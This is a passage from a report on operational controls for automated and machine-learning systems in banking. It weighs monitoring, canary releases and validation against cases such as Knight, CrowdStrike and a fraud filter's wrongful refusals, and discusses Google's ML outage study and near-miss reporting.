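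Monitoring would have reduced the number of wrongful refusals even if nobody had foreseen the problem. The filter wrongly refused about 188,000 claims over 253 days. If these were spread evenly and the bank had stopped the filter after 30 days because too many refusals were proving wrong, the total would have been about 22,000. If the bank had also started the filter on only a tenth of the claims, the total would have been about 2,200.

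No test of the fraud flags could have prevented the harm at Wells Fargo, because it came from freezing a customer's whole account over one suspicious deposit, and the flags themselves may have been excellent. A validator who followed SR 11-7 closely could have objected to the misuse of a sound model, but few validators ask whether customers can still get their wages after a freeze.

Monitoring is the only control that would have helped in all six cases, but in most of them a machine or person would also have needed the authority to stop things immediately. A canary release would clearly have worked only at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, where a new file caused an immediate crash. Better remedies for customers would have helped most at the two banks, where the systems worked as their owners intended.

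### Outages in a machine-learning system at Google

Six cases are too few to show which faults are common. The nearest thing to a count is *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), a study of outages in one of Google's oldest and largest machine-learning pipelines, the chain of programs that prepares data, trains models and puts them into use. It classifies the outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from spreading the work over many computers. Most of the outages had causes that were not specific to machine learning.

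Two later accounts give figures for this. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures (62.5%) were not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes were a scheduling program's mistake or data from several sources joined incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), slides by another Google engineer about the same study, classes 30% of the causes as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. That would put 70% outside machine learning. The difference between the two figures probably comes from borderline cases, and both are well over half.

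The study covers roughly a decade of outages, all before mid-2020, at a company with far better engineering than most banks. The newer cases fit the same pattern. Cloudflare's database query, CrowdStrike's missing input and Knight's forgotten server would all have counted as ordinary software faults. A bank whose validators look only at the model would miss the causes of six or seven outages in ten.

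The share would be lower if the study had counted harm. It counts outages, which are visible breakdowns, and leaves out models that merely get worse at their job. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, says that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents first come to light in public. According to the Stanford notes, much of what looks on a dashboard like a change in the world is really an internal error, such as a bug in the data feed or the wrong version of a model. When a drift alarm sounds, a bank should therefore check its own systems before retraining a model.

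### Faults that never become public

The six cases can show how a control might fail, but not how often it succeeds, because a public failure has already got past whatever controls the firm had. Suppose canary releases at a group of banks stop 95 of 100 bad updates, and one of the five that reach every customer makes the news. Someone who studied only the news would find the one canary release that failed and none of the 95 that worked.

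Records of faults caught before launch would fill the gap, but firms rarely publish them. This report has already described two exceptions, neither involving payments. Microsoft counted 155 critical failures that its program stopped early in a rollout, and the checking program's shadow run exposed a recurring false alarm. Microsoft also had a fault that passed the canary stage and appeared later in one French region, which is about as good an outcome as possible when a canary misses a fault.

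Hindsight also makes every control look better than it was. Each failure seems to have needed only one more check, such as comparing the eight servers, putting a value in the 21st field or looking for duplicate rows. Beforehand, those were three of the thousands of checks that somebody might have proposed, and a firm that ran them all would never release anything. Knight's 97 e-mails may not have stood out then as they do now. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar messages that staff received on an ordinary day, and if there were 90 most mornings, nobody could have been expected to notice these.

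Knight had an earlier failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for fixing that problem without asking whether other systems could send out wrong orders. A limit on how much a system can do in a minute doesn't require anyone to predict the next fault. For a fraud model, that means a cap on blocks and freezes, and an alarm for when the model stops raising flags. Both controls take little enough work to justify without hindsight.

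Supervisors could collect the missing evidence. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to report major technology incidents, but they don't have to report faults that a shadow run catches before they harm anyone. US aviation has a better model, in which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in confidence to a NASA programme that publishes the reports without names. If banks reported faults in fraud models the same way, including the stage at which they found each one, supervisors could work out within a few years what share of faults each control catches.
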